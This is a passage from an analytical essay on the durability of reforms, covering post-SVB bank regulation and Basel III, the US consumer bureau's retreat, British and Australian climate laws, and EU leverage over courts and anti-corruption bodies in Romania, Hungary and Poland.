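The figures partly support this argument. Withdrawals of $140 billion would have taken about four fifths of the bank's deposits in two days, far more than the monthly loss assumed in the liquidity rule. The stress test used in 2022 would also have missed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, because its scenario was a recession in which rates fell.

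The Federal Reserve's inspector general issued a separate report in September 2023. According to Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), the inspector general criticized the supervisors more harshly than Barr did, and blamed the lighter rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks, distributed the article.

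In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, by then vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of another review, by the consultancy Starling. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), she said that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, but that some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right. The reviewers found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the supervisors' delay.

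Both reviews came from people with an interest in the outcome. Barr had helped write Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official and had led supervision since July 2022, so he had reason to blame his predecessor's rules. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule, as The American Prospect (2026) points out, and senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles. The Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report when Bowman spoke. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

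The case against the supervisors is stronger than the case against the looser rules, because the 2023 and 2026 reviews agree on it despite their opposite leanings. But the two explanations overlap. The 2023 review found that supervisors held back partly to avoid seeming to apply large-bank standards to a smaller bank against policymakers' wishes. If that is right, the loosening weakened enforcement even where supervisors kept their legal powers. Bowman's account directly contradicts this, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without Starling's evidence.

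### The Basel accords as a soft anchor

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, has agreed on minimum standards for banks since 1988. After the 2008 crisis it produced Basel III, a set of capital and liquidity standards that it completed in 2017. Regulators agreed on Basel III among themselves rather than by treaty, and each country must write its own rules to apply it. The committee grades members' rules and publishes the results, but it has no penalties and, unlike the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, no blacklist. In 2014 it graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept the main departures from the standards for years.

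The Basel accords target internationally active banks, which left American regulators considerable freedom over regional ones. The rules lasted best where Basel applied most clearly, since the 2019 changes kept the strictest standards for the eight American banks classed as globally systemically important. This is only weak evidence that the accords helped preserve the rules, because domestic politics also favored strict rules for the largest banks. Democrats who voted for the 2018 law could tell voters that it did little for Wall Street's largest banks.

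Basel mattered more as a ready proposal. American regulators were already preparing to adopt the last parts of Basel III when Silicon Valley Bank failed (Arnold & Porter, 2023), so they had a plan when the failure opened a policy window. In July 2023 they proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent overall. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets would also have had to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds when calculating their capital. Such losses were one of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses.

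The banks fought the plan with lobbying and television advertisements. They also cited Basel, arguing that the American proposal went further than the accord and would put them at a disadvantage abroad. An agreed standard can thus be used to oppose stricter national rules as well as weaker ones. In September 2024 Barr outlined a softer version that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by about 9 per cent and exempt banks with under $250 billion in assets from most of the changes. The agencies never formally issued it. Barr left the supervision post in February 2025, and Bowman took over in June.

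By June 2026 the Federal Reserve had a new proposal, which Wiener (2026) welcomed in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* because it would improve banks' returns on home loans. On 1 December Bowman told a House committee that the rules were long overdue and that she expected to finish them soon, according to Capital's Turkish news report *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. The Basel accord therefore kept the rules under discussion through a change of government but did little to determine their content.

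Other countries imposed almost no penalty on the United States for its delay, so foreign pressure gave it little reason not to repeal. Britain postponed its own version of the rules to 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, and the EU put off its rules on trading risk. Regulators hesitated to burden their own banks while a major competitor waited, so the American delay made it easier for other countries to delay too.

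### Elizabeth Warren and the consumer bureau

Elizabeth Warren is probably the best test in this case of what a reform champion can do. As a law professor she proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007, and after Dodd-Frank passed she spent a year setting it up. Senate Republicans opposed making her its director, so Obama nominated Richard Cordray instead. She won a Senate seat in 2012 and has held it since, which gave her the long-term influence that Dodd and Frank lost when they retired.

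Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed the 2014 swaps repeal and the 2018 law, but both passed, the second with the votes of 16 Democratic senators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's legal design protected it better than she could. Congress funds most agencies through annual spending bills, but the bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings, so a hostile committee cannot use those bills to cut its budget. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. However, it had ruled in 2020 that a president may dismiss the bureau's director at will, which lets a president install a director who stops much of its work.

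Trump's second administration did so in 2025. It halted work at the bureau and tried to lay off about 90 per cent of the staff, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). In November 2025 it announced that the bureau would stop requesting money. Its lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" meant its profits after interest costs, and that it had none. Three federal judges rejected that reading, the last in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an appeals court blocked a plan to cut the staff by about two thirds.

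The courts have kept the bureau open but have not made it work as before. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. Staff numbers fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, which reports these figures, adds that the bureau used to begin about 29 enforcement actions a year but began one between April 2025 and October 2026, with a fine of $1.

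The bureau also terminated 16 existing orders against companies in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. Its leaders say they are focusing on identifiable harm to consumers and on voluntary repayment. New cases fell from 29 a year to one in eighteen months, which is more than the usual narrowing of priorities under a new government would explain. The bureau's statute remains in place, but most of its enforcement has stopped. Its employees' union, state attorneys general and consumer groups brought the lawsuits that kept it open, while Warren's efforts brought publicity and letters from senators.

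### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

The law professor John Coffee predicted much of this in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that the intensity of financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve", rising after a crash and falling as markets return to normal. Investors and taxpayers rarely organise because they are numerous and each has little at stake, whereas banks are few and have a great deal at stake. A crash briefly lets politicians overcome this imbalance and pass a law, but they leave the details to agencies. The banks then lobby the agencies and committees after the public has moved on. Coffee's curve describes the rules and their enforcement, whereas Downs's issue-attention cycle describes how interested the public is.

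Coffee was answering scholars such as Roberta Romano, who thought that legislators write bad laws in a panic and should make those laws expire unless Congress renews them. He objected that renewal would come up just when the banks had the most influence and the public had the least interest. A sunset clause protected airline deregulation, but one in Dodd-Frank would have given the banks an automatic repeal. Romano's side has a point about the $50 billion threshold, which even Frank came to regard as too low.

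The curve fits the years from 2010 to 2019 well, but later years less so. The bank failures of 2023 should have pushed regulation up again, and did for a few months, but the capital proposal was already shrinking by September 2024. One likely reason is that the rescue spared depositors any losses, so few voters had a grievance to keep attention on the subject. In 2026 the Federal Reserve finished changes to its stress tests that average two years' results and invite public comment on the scenarios. It expects little effect on total capital requirements. Barr, still a governor, dissented and said the changes would significantly weaken the tests, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report.

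Bank regulation has not returned to its starting point either. The largest American banks' common equity rose from about 5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 per cent at the end of 2017, and much of that increase has lasted. Peters and Hogwood's counts of federal organisations showed the same pattern.

Party control may explain the bureau's history better than public attention does. Its enforcement collapsed within weeks of a new president taking office, too quickly for a slow decline in public interest to be the cause. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Ballard Spahr, a law firm that advises lenders, suggests in *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) that the bureau could regain its former stature in January 2029, when the next president takes office. If it recovers then without another crash, Coffee's mechanism will explain little of the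 recovery.

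## Carbon laws in Britain and Australia

Enforcement at the American consumer bureau collapsed within weeks of a change of president. Agreement between the main parties ought to protect a reform from such swings, and two climate laws offer a test. Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 almost unanimously. Australia's Parliament passed a carbon price in 2011 with a margin of two votes in the lower house, and a new government repealed it less than three years later. The British Act is still in force, but in October 2025 the Conservatives, who had helped create it, promised to repeal it.

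### The campaign for a British climate law

Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, drafted a climate bill in early 2005 because they thought the government's plan was inadequate. Three prominent MPs, one from each main party, introduced it in Parliament that July. The "Big Ask" campaign for the bill won the support of 412 MPs and more than 100 organisations, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025).

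The Labour government resisted a climate change bill until the Conservatives took up the idea. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005, after the party's third consecutive election defeat, and used climate policy to improve its image. In September 2006 he published his own draft bill. A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, recalled Miliband saying that Labour could not be the only major party against a bill, and the government announced one that November. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, believes Cameron's enthusiasm also helped Miliband persuade a sceptical Treasury to accept legally binding targets. In October 2008, 465 MPs, including 131 Conservatives, voted for the Climate Change Act, and five Conservatives voted against it.

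The consensus therefore came from competition between two parties that each wanted to look at least as green as the other, though neither had decided how much it was willing to pay.

### How the Act works

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* legally requires a minister to cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions by a set percentage from their 1990 level by 2050. The percentage was originally 80. Ministers can change it by order, without a new act, but only after significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy. They must take advice first, and publish their reasons if they don't follow it.

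Ministers must also set carbon budgets, each of which caps emissions over five years. They set each budget 12 years ahead so that companies can plan, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. Ed Miliband, David's brother and then energy secretary, laid the seventh before Parliament in June (Miliband, 2026). It allows 535 million tonnes of emissions from 2038 to 2042, an average of 107 million tonnes a year, compared with a little over 400 million in 2024. Because the cap covers five years, a mild winter can make up for a cold one.

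The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends the level of each budget and reports every year on progress. Cameron wanted it to set the targets, but Labour refused, so it only advises. *Analysis*, by ECIU, a think tank that supports climate action, explains that ministers may set a budget higher or lower than the committee recommends.

Finally, ministers must prepare policies capable of meeting the budgets, present them to Parliament and reply to the committee's annual reports. If they miss a budget, they must explain how they will make up the excess later, but they face no fine. The Act places no duty on companies or households and leaves the choice of policies to the government.

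### What the Act changed

Much of the evidence on the Act's influence comes from interviews. In *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) found that most interviewees thought the Act had changed how government handled climate change, making policy better informed and more forward-looking and giving officials a statutory timetable. BIEE, the British Institute of Energy Economics, lists the interviewees as civil servants, advisers, ministers and shadow ministers, backbench MPs, commentators and people from industry. Many of them had worked within the system and may have overrated it. The same three researchers had published an earlier assessment, *10 Years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018), with a grant from the European Climate Foundation, which funds work on the transition away from fossil fuels.

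Years before any main party proposed repeal, the interviewees disagreed about whether the Act gave enough protection against political backsliding.

The committee also seems to have influenced particular decisions. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) credit its recommendations with a key role in the 2013 reform of the electricity market, which gave wind farms and other low-carbon generators long-term contracts at a guaranteed price. In 2011 the Treasury worried that Britain was moving faster than its neighbours, and the government accepted the fourth carbon budget on condition that it could review the level in 2014. The Act allows ministers to loosen a budget only if the reasons behind it have changed significantly. The committee advised that those reasons had not changed significantly, and ministers left the budget unchanged.

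The courts enforced the duty to plan, though they could not order ministers to build anything. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's plan for the sixth carbon budget unlawful because it lacked detail on how the policies would meet the target, and in May 2024 it rejected the revised version too. Friends of the Earth, which had drafted the original bill, was among the groups that sued.

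Britain's emissions in 2024 were about half their 1990 level, mainly because power companies stopped burning coal. The Climate Change Act contributed to the fall, though European air pollution rules would have closed many of the old coal plants anyway.

In June 2019, near the end of Theresa May's time as prime minister, her Conservative government raised the 2050 target from an 80 per cent emissions cut to 100 per cent, usually called net zero. MPs approved the change after about 90 minutes of debate, without a recorded vote. The sixth carbon budget, in 2021, did not get a full Commons debate, ECIU notes, because a small committee of MPs dealt with it. The consensus made the targets easy to pass, but few MPs had to defend the cost of the targets in public.

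### Australia's carbon price

Australia also had a consensus on emissions trading for about two years. Both main parties promised it at the 2007 election, and in late 2009 the Labor government negotiated a bill with Malcolm Turnbull, leader of the opposition Liberal Party. Liberal MPs who objected then replaced Turnbull with Tony Abbott, by 42 votes to 41. The Senate rejected the bill the next day. The Greens also voted against it because they thought it was too weak.

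Days before Australia's August 2010 election, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. Neither side won a majority, so she formed a minority government with the support of a Green MP and three independents, and agreed with them to put a price on carbon. The Clean Energy Act passed the House of Representatives by 74 votes to 72 in October 2011 and the Senate by 36 to 32 in November.

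From 1 July 2012 a few hundred large Australian emitters, including power stations and mines, paid A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas they released. The price rose to A$24.15 a year later, and emissions trading was to set it from 2015. More than half the revenue went to households through tax cuts and higher pensions. The Treasury expected the price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and the compensation to be worth A$10.10.

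Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax" and accused Gillard of breaking her promise. Electricity bills were rising steeply, mostly because network companies were spending heavily on poles and wires. The carbon price added about 10 per cent, but the opposition blamed it for much more. Abbott's former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, said in 2017 that the policy had not really been a carbon tax and that the label had been "brutal retail politics".

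Abbott won the 2013 election easily. The Senate, where Labor and the Greens still had a majority, rejected repeal in March 2014, but new senators took their seats in July and the repeal passed on 17 July by 39 votes to 32. A party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer supplied the deciding votes but refused to abolish two bodies set up with the carbon price, a state-owned green investment bank and the Climate Change Authority, an advisory committee modelled on Britain's. The government ignored the authority's earlier recommendation of a much tougher target for 2020, and the authority soon had very few staff.

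The tax cuts and pension increases were meant to build support for the carbon price, but they did not depend on it, so voters kept them when the price was repealed.

### Emissions under the price and after it

Emissions from Australia's main eastern electricity grid were 8.2 per cent lower over the two years of the carbon price than over the two years before it. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo, economists at the Australian National University, estimated in 2014 that the price had cut them by 11 to 17 million tonnes. Falling electricity demand and new wind and solar capacity also contributed. Some of the reduction was temporary, since hydroelectric companies ran down their reservoirs to sell as much power as they could while the price lasted. Grid emissions rose again in the year after repeal, then fell in later years as old coal plants closed.

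Abbott replaced the carbon price with a A$2.55 billion fund that paid companies and landowners to reduce or store emissions, so taxpayers bore the cost instead of polluters. His government also created a "safeguard mechanism", which set emissions limits for large industrial sites, but the limits were too loose to constrain most of them. Labor returned to power in 2022, wrote targets for 2030 and 2050 into law, and tightened the mechanism. Since July 2023 the limits for about 200 sites have fallen by 4.9 per cent a year, and a site that exceeds its limit must buy credits. Part of Australia's economy therefore has a carbon price again, although the government does not call it a tax. In November 2025 the Liberals dropped their support for net zero.

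### How much did consensus matter?

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in the lower house | 465 to 5 | 74 to 72 |
| Who had to act | Ministers | A few hundred large emitters |
| When voters noticed a cost | Gradually, through other policies | Before the price even began |
| Legal position in late 2026 | In force, with targets to 2050 | Repealed in 2014, partly replaced in 2023 |

The British Act required ministers to set targets, while the Australian one charged companies for their emissions. The contrast between them is therefore only limited evidence that consensus makes laws last, though it fits Maltzman and Shipan's finding that contested laws are more likely to be amended. A fairer comparison for the Australian price is the carbon tax on power stations that Britain introduced in 2013. The government planned to raise it steadily through the decade, but in 2014 it announced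 a freeze at £18 a tonne. The tax has survived, partly because it raises revenue for the Treasury, but at well below the planned rate.

British governments also weakened other climate policies while leaving the Act unchanged. Consensus protected the framework better than it protected policies that cost people money. A Conservative government scrapped a standard for zero-carbon homes in 2015, and in 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, a delay that Labour later reversed.

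But it did protect the framework. Five Conservative prime ministers governed from 2010 to 2024, and none tried to repeal the Act, even though the Treasury often disliked its consequences. Australia repealed its carbon price after the first change of government.

### How the British consensus broke

Kemi Badenoch, who became Conservative leader after the party's defeat in 2024, abandoned the net zero target early in 2025 and promised on 2 October to repeal the whole Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), a brief for its supporters, argued that the Act forced ministers to adopt policies that raised bills and damaged industry while global emissions kept rising. It promised an energy strategy that prioritised cheap energy.

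Carbon Brief points out that the Act does not prescribe any policy, and that gas prices were the main cause of high bills. The Climate Change Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at about 0.2 per cent of national income. The Conservatives are still partly right, because the Act does limit ministers' choices. The court rulings showed that a government cannot accept a carbon budget and then do too little to meet it.

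Only 18 months earlier, Claire Coutinho, the party's energy spokeswoman, had written as energy secretary of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its targets. Murray reported in *A terrible decision for business* that business groups opposed the pledge to ditch the climate law. May called it a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). But by then May and Cameron sat in the House of Lords, and neither had any control over the party's policy.

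Two changes probably explain the reversal. First, power stations had already made the easiest cuts, and the next ones affect households directly. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* lists heat pumps, electric cars and less meat and dairy among the changes the committee expects people to make. This is the stage of the issue-attention cycle at which the public realises the cost, though it came more than a decade after the law. Second, Reform UK, a populist party that promised to scrap net zero, had risen to lead the polls by the time Badenoch made her pledge. Cameron had gained in 2006 by moving towards climate action, but by 2025 the Conservatives were losing voters to a party that opposed it.

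The new division was visible in June 2026, when Parliament passed the seventh carbon budget by 329 to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

| Party | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 264 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 50 | 0 |
| Green | 5 | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 0 |
| Scottish National Party | 3 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0 | 85 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 6 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 0 | 1 |
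| Independents | 3 | 1 |

The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about the budget's effect on energy prices and industry, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Such a statement does not block an order.

The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie planned to ask the Commons on 2 September for permission to bring in a repeal bill, but the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings wrote in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that he dropped the plan the night before. She acknowledged that the reason may have been procedural, since he had just become shadow energy secretary and such motions are for backbenchers. His promotion gives little reason to think that the party was reconsidering repeal.

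Labour replaced Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham as prime minister in July 2026. At the UN climate summit in Turkey that November, Burnham repeated Britain's commitment to net zero, while Reform's deputy leader, Richard Tice, said that abandoning it would save tens of billions of pounds a year, according to London Business News' *A bunch of waffling delegates*. The next general election is due by August 2029. Boston 25 News' *UK Conservative leader says the party is reviving* reported that opinion polls in October 2026 put the Conservatives behind both Labour and Reform. Badenoch has ruled out a pact with Reform, but a Reform government would also want repeal, so it could happen without a Conservative victory.

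### What the Act could do against a hostile majority

Britain's Parliament can repeal any act, including the Climate Change Act, by a simple majority. A repeal bill would need the approval of both Houses, but the Lords can delay most bills by only about a year and by convention do not block bills promised in the winning party's manifesto. One bill could abolish the 2050 target, the committee and every carbon budget up to 2042. A government that tried to lower the target by order would face more obstacles. It would have to show that the science or international law had changed, seek the committee's advice, and win a vote in the Lords, who can reject an order outright.

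The Act's institutions are most useful against a government that wants to neglect the targets without voting to remove them. The committee publishes evidence that policy is falling short, and campaigners can take that evidence to court, but even then the effect is limited. In June 2026 the Act's committee found that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). That November the ESNZ Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises energy and net zero policy, criticised ministers for failing to follow advice from the Act's committee about preparing for a hotter climate. Both governments in this period supported the Act.

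Some of the investment would outlast repeal. Wind farms hold contracts for 15 years or more, and breaking them would expose the government to large compensation claims. CBI Economics, the consultancy of Britain's main business lobby, estimated in 2026 that the net zero economy supports 1.1 million workers. Many of them may not think their jobs depend on climate law, and business opposition did not stop the Conservatives from pledging repeal. Airline deregulation was better protected because the surviving airlines' whole way of operating depended on it.

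Foreign commitments are a modest obstacle to repeal. Estelle Dehon, a climate barrister, told Carbon Brief that repealing the Act without a similar replacement would breach Britain's obligations under the climate treaties and human rights law. Her view is open to challenge, because Britain belonged to climate treaties for years before it had the Act, and the Paris Agreement, which the United States has left twice, lets each country decide how to meet its own target. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union has more force. It commits both sides not to weaken climate protection in ways that affect trade, and either side may suspend the agreement after a sufficiently serious breach of its climate terms. But the EU would have to decide that British climate law was worth a trade dispute. It made no such effort over Australia, which agreed in 2012 to link its emissions trading scheme to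 Europe's but abandoned the plan two years later when it repealed its carbon price.

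## Courts and anti-corruption bodies in Romania, Poland and Hungary

The European Union has a great deal of power over countries that want to join it, because they must first adopt set reforms, a requirement called accession conditionality. Hungary and Poland joined in 2004 and Romania in 2007, all after changing their courts and prosecution services to qualify. Each later had a government that tried to bring judges or prosecutors under tighter political control. These attempts partly failed in Romania but largely succeeded in Hungary and Poland, where new governments are now trying to undo the results.

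### How a country joins

EU leaders set the conditions for membership at Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition, and the ability to apply the whole body of EU law. As CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) points out, the leaders also named the Union's capacity to absorb new members as a consideration. Candidates cannot control that capacity, so a country can meet every condition and still have to wait.

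The process has several stages:

1. The country applies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends it a long questionnaire and gives an opinion on whether it is ready.
2. The member states decide, unanimously, whether to accept it as a candidate and when to open negotiations.
3. Commission officials compare the country's laws with EU law, subject by subject. For the countries that joined in 2004 they divided EU law into 31 "chapters". The two sides negotiate over timing and temporary exceptions, since the candidate has to accept the rules themselves.
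4. The Commission publishes regular reports on the country's progress. The member states close a chapter only when all of them are satisfied. In later rounds they also set benchmarks that a candidate must meet before it can open or close a chapter.
5. The governments sign an accession treaty. The European Parliament must consent, and every member state must ratify.

Any EU member can block a candidate's entry until the last stage is complete. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of negotiating countries because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's treatment of his opponents. He lost power the next year, and Slovakia caught up in time to join in 2004. The political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, who studied the eastern candidates, found that compliance depended mainly on whether the promise to admit and the threat to exclude were both credible. It also depended on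 what the government stood to lose, since few rulers would adopt a reform that was likely to remove them from office.

They also warned that candidate countries had often adopted the rules only superficially. Officials in Brussels can easily check that a law on judicial independence exists, but it is much harder to check whether ministers still put pressure on judges.

### Why the leverage falls on the day of entry

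Once a country joins, the EU can no longer threaten to keep it out, and the treaties contain no way to expel a member. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, governments can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's values, but only if all the others first agree that the breach exists. The Commission can also bring an infringement case against a member in the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine a state that disobeys its rulings, but each case covers a particular breach and usually takes years.

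A new member also gains a vote, and on some subjects a veto, so other governments may need its cooperation. In the earlier calculation, joining sharply reduces both the penalty L and the chance q that outsiders will apply it.

### Romania's anti-corruption directorate

Romania's Social Democratic government, under Adrian Năstase, set up a special anti-corruption prosecution office in 2002 as it sought to join the EU. The office had little success against senior politicians until Monica Macovei, a human rights lawyer who belonged to no party, became justice minister in December 2004. She changed its leadership, and it became the National Anticorruption Directorate, known by its Romanian initials, DNA.

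The accession timetable helped her. Romania signed its accession treaty in April 2005, and one clause let the other governments delay its entry from 2007 to 2008 if it fell behind on commitments that included judicial reform. They could do this by qualified majority, whereas delaying Bulgaria, which was due to join on the same day, would generally have required unanimity.

Romania joined the EU on 1 January 2007. The Senate passed a motion against Macovei in February, and the prime minister dropped her in a reshuffle in April. The EU had praised her reforms, and her removal so soon after entry is what one would expect if ministers had tolerated her for the sake of membership.

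But her directorate survived. Daniel Morar, the prosecutor she had chosen to run it, stayed until 2012. That year the High Court sent Năstase to prison for illegal campaign funding. Laura Codruța Kovesi, a former prosecutor general, took over in 2013 after Victor Ponta, the Social Democratic prime minister, nominated her. Two years later her prosecutors put Ponta on trial, but the court acquitted him.

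According to the directorate's annual reports, courts issued final convictions against 1,138 of its defendants in 2014, 879 in 2016 and 713 in 2017. They acquitted roughly one defendant in ten in 2016 and 2017. Between 2013 and early 2018 the directorate sent 14 current or former ministers and 53 members of parliament to trial.

Some of the criticism of the directorate was fair. Romania's domestic intelligence service had carried out wiretaps for prosecutors until the Constitutional Court stopped this in 2016. The service and the prosecutors had worked under secret agreements, which the court ruled unconstitutional in 2019. Politicians who wanted to weaken the directorate for their own reasons could therefore point to real abuses.

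### Monitoring after entry

To keep some of its leverage over Romania and Bulgaria after they joined, the EU created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism in December 2006, under which the Commission continued to report on both countries. Romania had four benchmarks: a more transparent and efficient judicial process, an agency to check officials' wealth and conflicts of interest, impartial investigations of high-level corruption, and measures against corruption in local government.

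The mechanism had weak penalties. For three years the other members could have refused to recognise some Romanian court decisions, but they never did. The reports still had force because the Netherlands and other governments cited them as a reason to keep Romania out of the Schengen area, where people travel without passport checks. Romania did not join fully until 2025.

Bulgaria had the same monitoring as Romania, with six benchmarks, but no prosecutor's office with a comparable record, and its courts convicted very few senior politicians. This suggests that monitoring mostly helped people who were already working against corruption. It gave Romanian prosecutors and judges an outside authority to cite against ministers. The Commission closed the mechanism for both countries in September 2023.

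### The decree of January 2017

Romania's Social Democrats won the December 2016 election. Late on 31 January 2017, without a vote in parliament, the new government issued an emergency decree that made abuse of office a crime only if it caused losses of at least 200,000 lei, about €44,000. Liviu Dragnea, the party's leader, faced an abuse-of-office charge over about 108,000 lei, less than the new threshold.

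Crowds gathered that night. The Commission's president and first vice-president said that the fight against corruption "needs to be advanced, not undone", and several Western embassies also objected. By Sunday 5 February around half a million people were protesting across the country, in the largest demonstrations since the fall of communism. The government repealed the decree that day, before its changes to the criminal code took effect, and the justice minister resigned soon afterwards.

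The protests worked quickly because the decree was easy to understand and it was obvious who would benefit. Foreign criticism probably encouraged the protesters, but the EU could not have imposed any penalty within five days. This fits Moravcsik's point that an outside commitment needs people at home who respond to it.

The ruling party then turned to ordinary legislation. In 2017 and 2018 it changed the laws on judges and prosecutors and set up a special section to investigate offences by magistrates, which governments could use to intimidate them. Protests against these bills were smaller, and most of the changes became law.

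### Kovesi's dismissal and the rulings that followed

In February 2018 the justice minister, Tudorel Toader, asked for Kovesi's dismissal, accusing her of exceeding her powers and damaging Romania's image abroad. President Klaus Iohannis, a centre-right opponent of the government, refused. On 30 May the Constitutional Court ruled that the president could check only whether the request was lawful, not whether it was justified, and ordered him to dismiss her. He did so on 9 July.

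In May 2020 the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the convention whose origins Moravcsik studied, held that Romania had violated Kovesi's right to a court hearing, because no judge could review the reasons for her dismissal. It also held that the dismissal had violated her freedom of expression, because it followed her criticism of the government's legal changes. In May 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the monitoring mechanism's benchmarks were legally binding on Romania. Romania's parliament abolished the special section for magistrates in 2022.

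Kovesi did not get her old job back, but in 2019, despite her own government's opposition, the EU chose her for a more powerful one as the first head of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Hodea (2026), in *Schimbare oficială la vârful Parchetului European*, reports that the German prosecutor Andrés Ritter has succeeded her after her seven-year term.

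The courts and parliament also damaged the directorate's work in a less visible way. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that had let investigators restart the time limit for prosecuting a crime. Parliament failed to replace the rule for four years, and in 2022 the court held that nothing could have restarted the limit during the gap. Defendants in old corruption cases could then argue that time had run out, and many went free.

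### The directorate in 2026

In December 2025 thousands of people protested again after the investigative outlet Recorder reported on large corruption cases that had ended without convictions. Several prosecutors publicly accused the directorate's head, Marius Voineag, of slowing major investigations (Bernes, *En Rumania, nombran personalidades controvertidas en la cúpula de la justicia*). In April 2026 President Nicușor Dan made Voineag deputy prosecutor general and put Viorel Cerbu in charge of the directorate (Prompt Media, *Președintele Nicușor Dan a semnat decretele de numire a noilor șefi*, 2026). Six months into the job, Cerbu said that four problems were slowing investigations and announced that he would merge the two central investigative sections (Voicu, *Schimbări majore la vârful DNA, anunțate de procurorul șef Viorel Cerbu*, 2026).

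The directorate has therefore outlasted its champions and the EU's monitoring, and it still brings cases. Its effect on corruption is harder to see, so Transparency International's distinction between an institution's survival and its impact fits Romania well. Romania scored 44 out of 100 on the Corruption Perceptions Index in 2012 and 46 in 2024. The index measures the opinions of experts and business people, and a wave of trials can make a country look more corrupt, but the scores give no sign of a large improvement.

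### How Hungary and Poland remade their courts

In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and two thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' support. They enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, let the governing majority nominate its judges alone, and took away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. They gave the head of a new judicial office wide powers over appointments and chose a lawyer married to a leading Fidesz politician for the post. They cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed more than 200 judges within about a year.

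Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won the presidency and then a parliamentary majority in 2015, but it had too few seats to change the constitution, so it worked through ordinary laws and disputed appointments. The outgoing parliament had elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional, including two for seats that were not yet vacant. According to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize*, the new majority cancelled all five elections and chose its own judges, three of whom took seats that other judges already lawfully held.

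The next target was the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates Polish judges. From 2018 politicians rather than judges chose its 15 judge members, according to the Slovak news report *Poľský prezident zablokoval reformu súdnictva, tvrdo zasiahol vládu Donalda Tuska* (SITA). The council then nominated thousands of judges whose status is now in doubt. A new Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court could suspend judges and cut their pay.

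### What lawsuits, fines and frozen money achieved

Speed mattered in two similar cases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges in November 2012, months after the affected judges had left. The government raised the age again and offered them compensation or reinstatement, but by then other people held many of the senior posts. In 2018 PiS lowered the retirement age in Poland's Supreme Court from 70 to 65, which affected more than a third of its judges, including its president. That October the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change while the case continued. Poland reversed it within weeks, and the judges went back to work.

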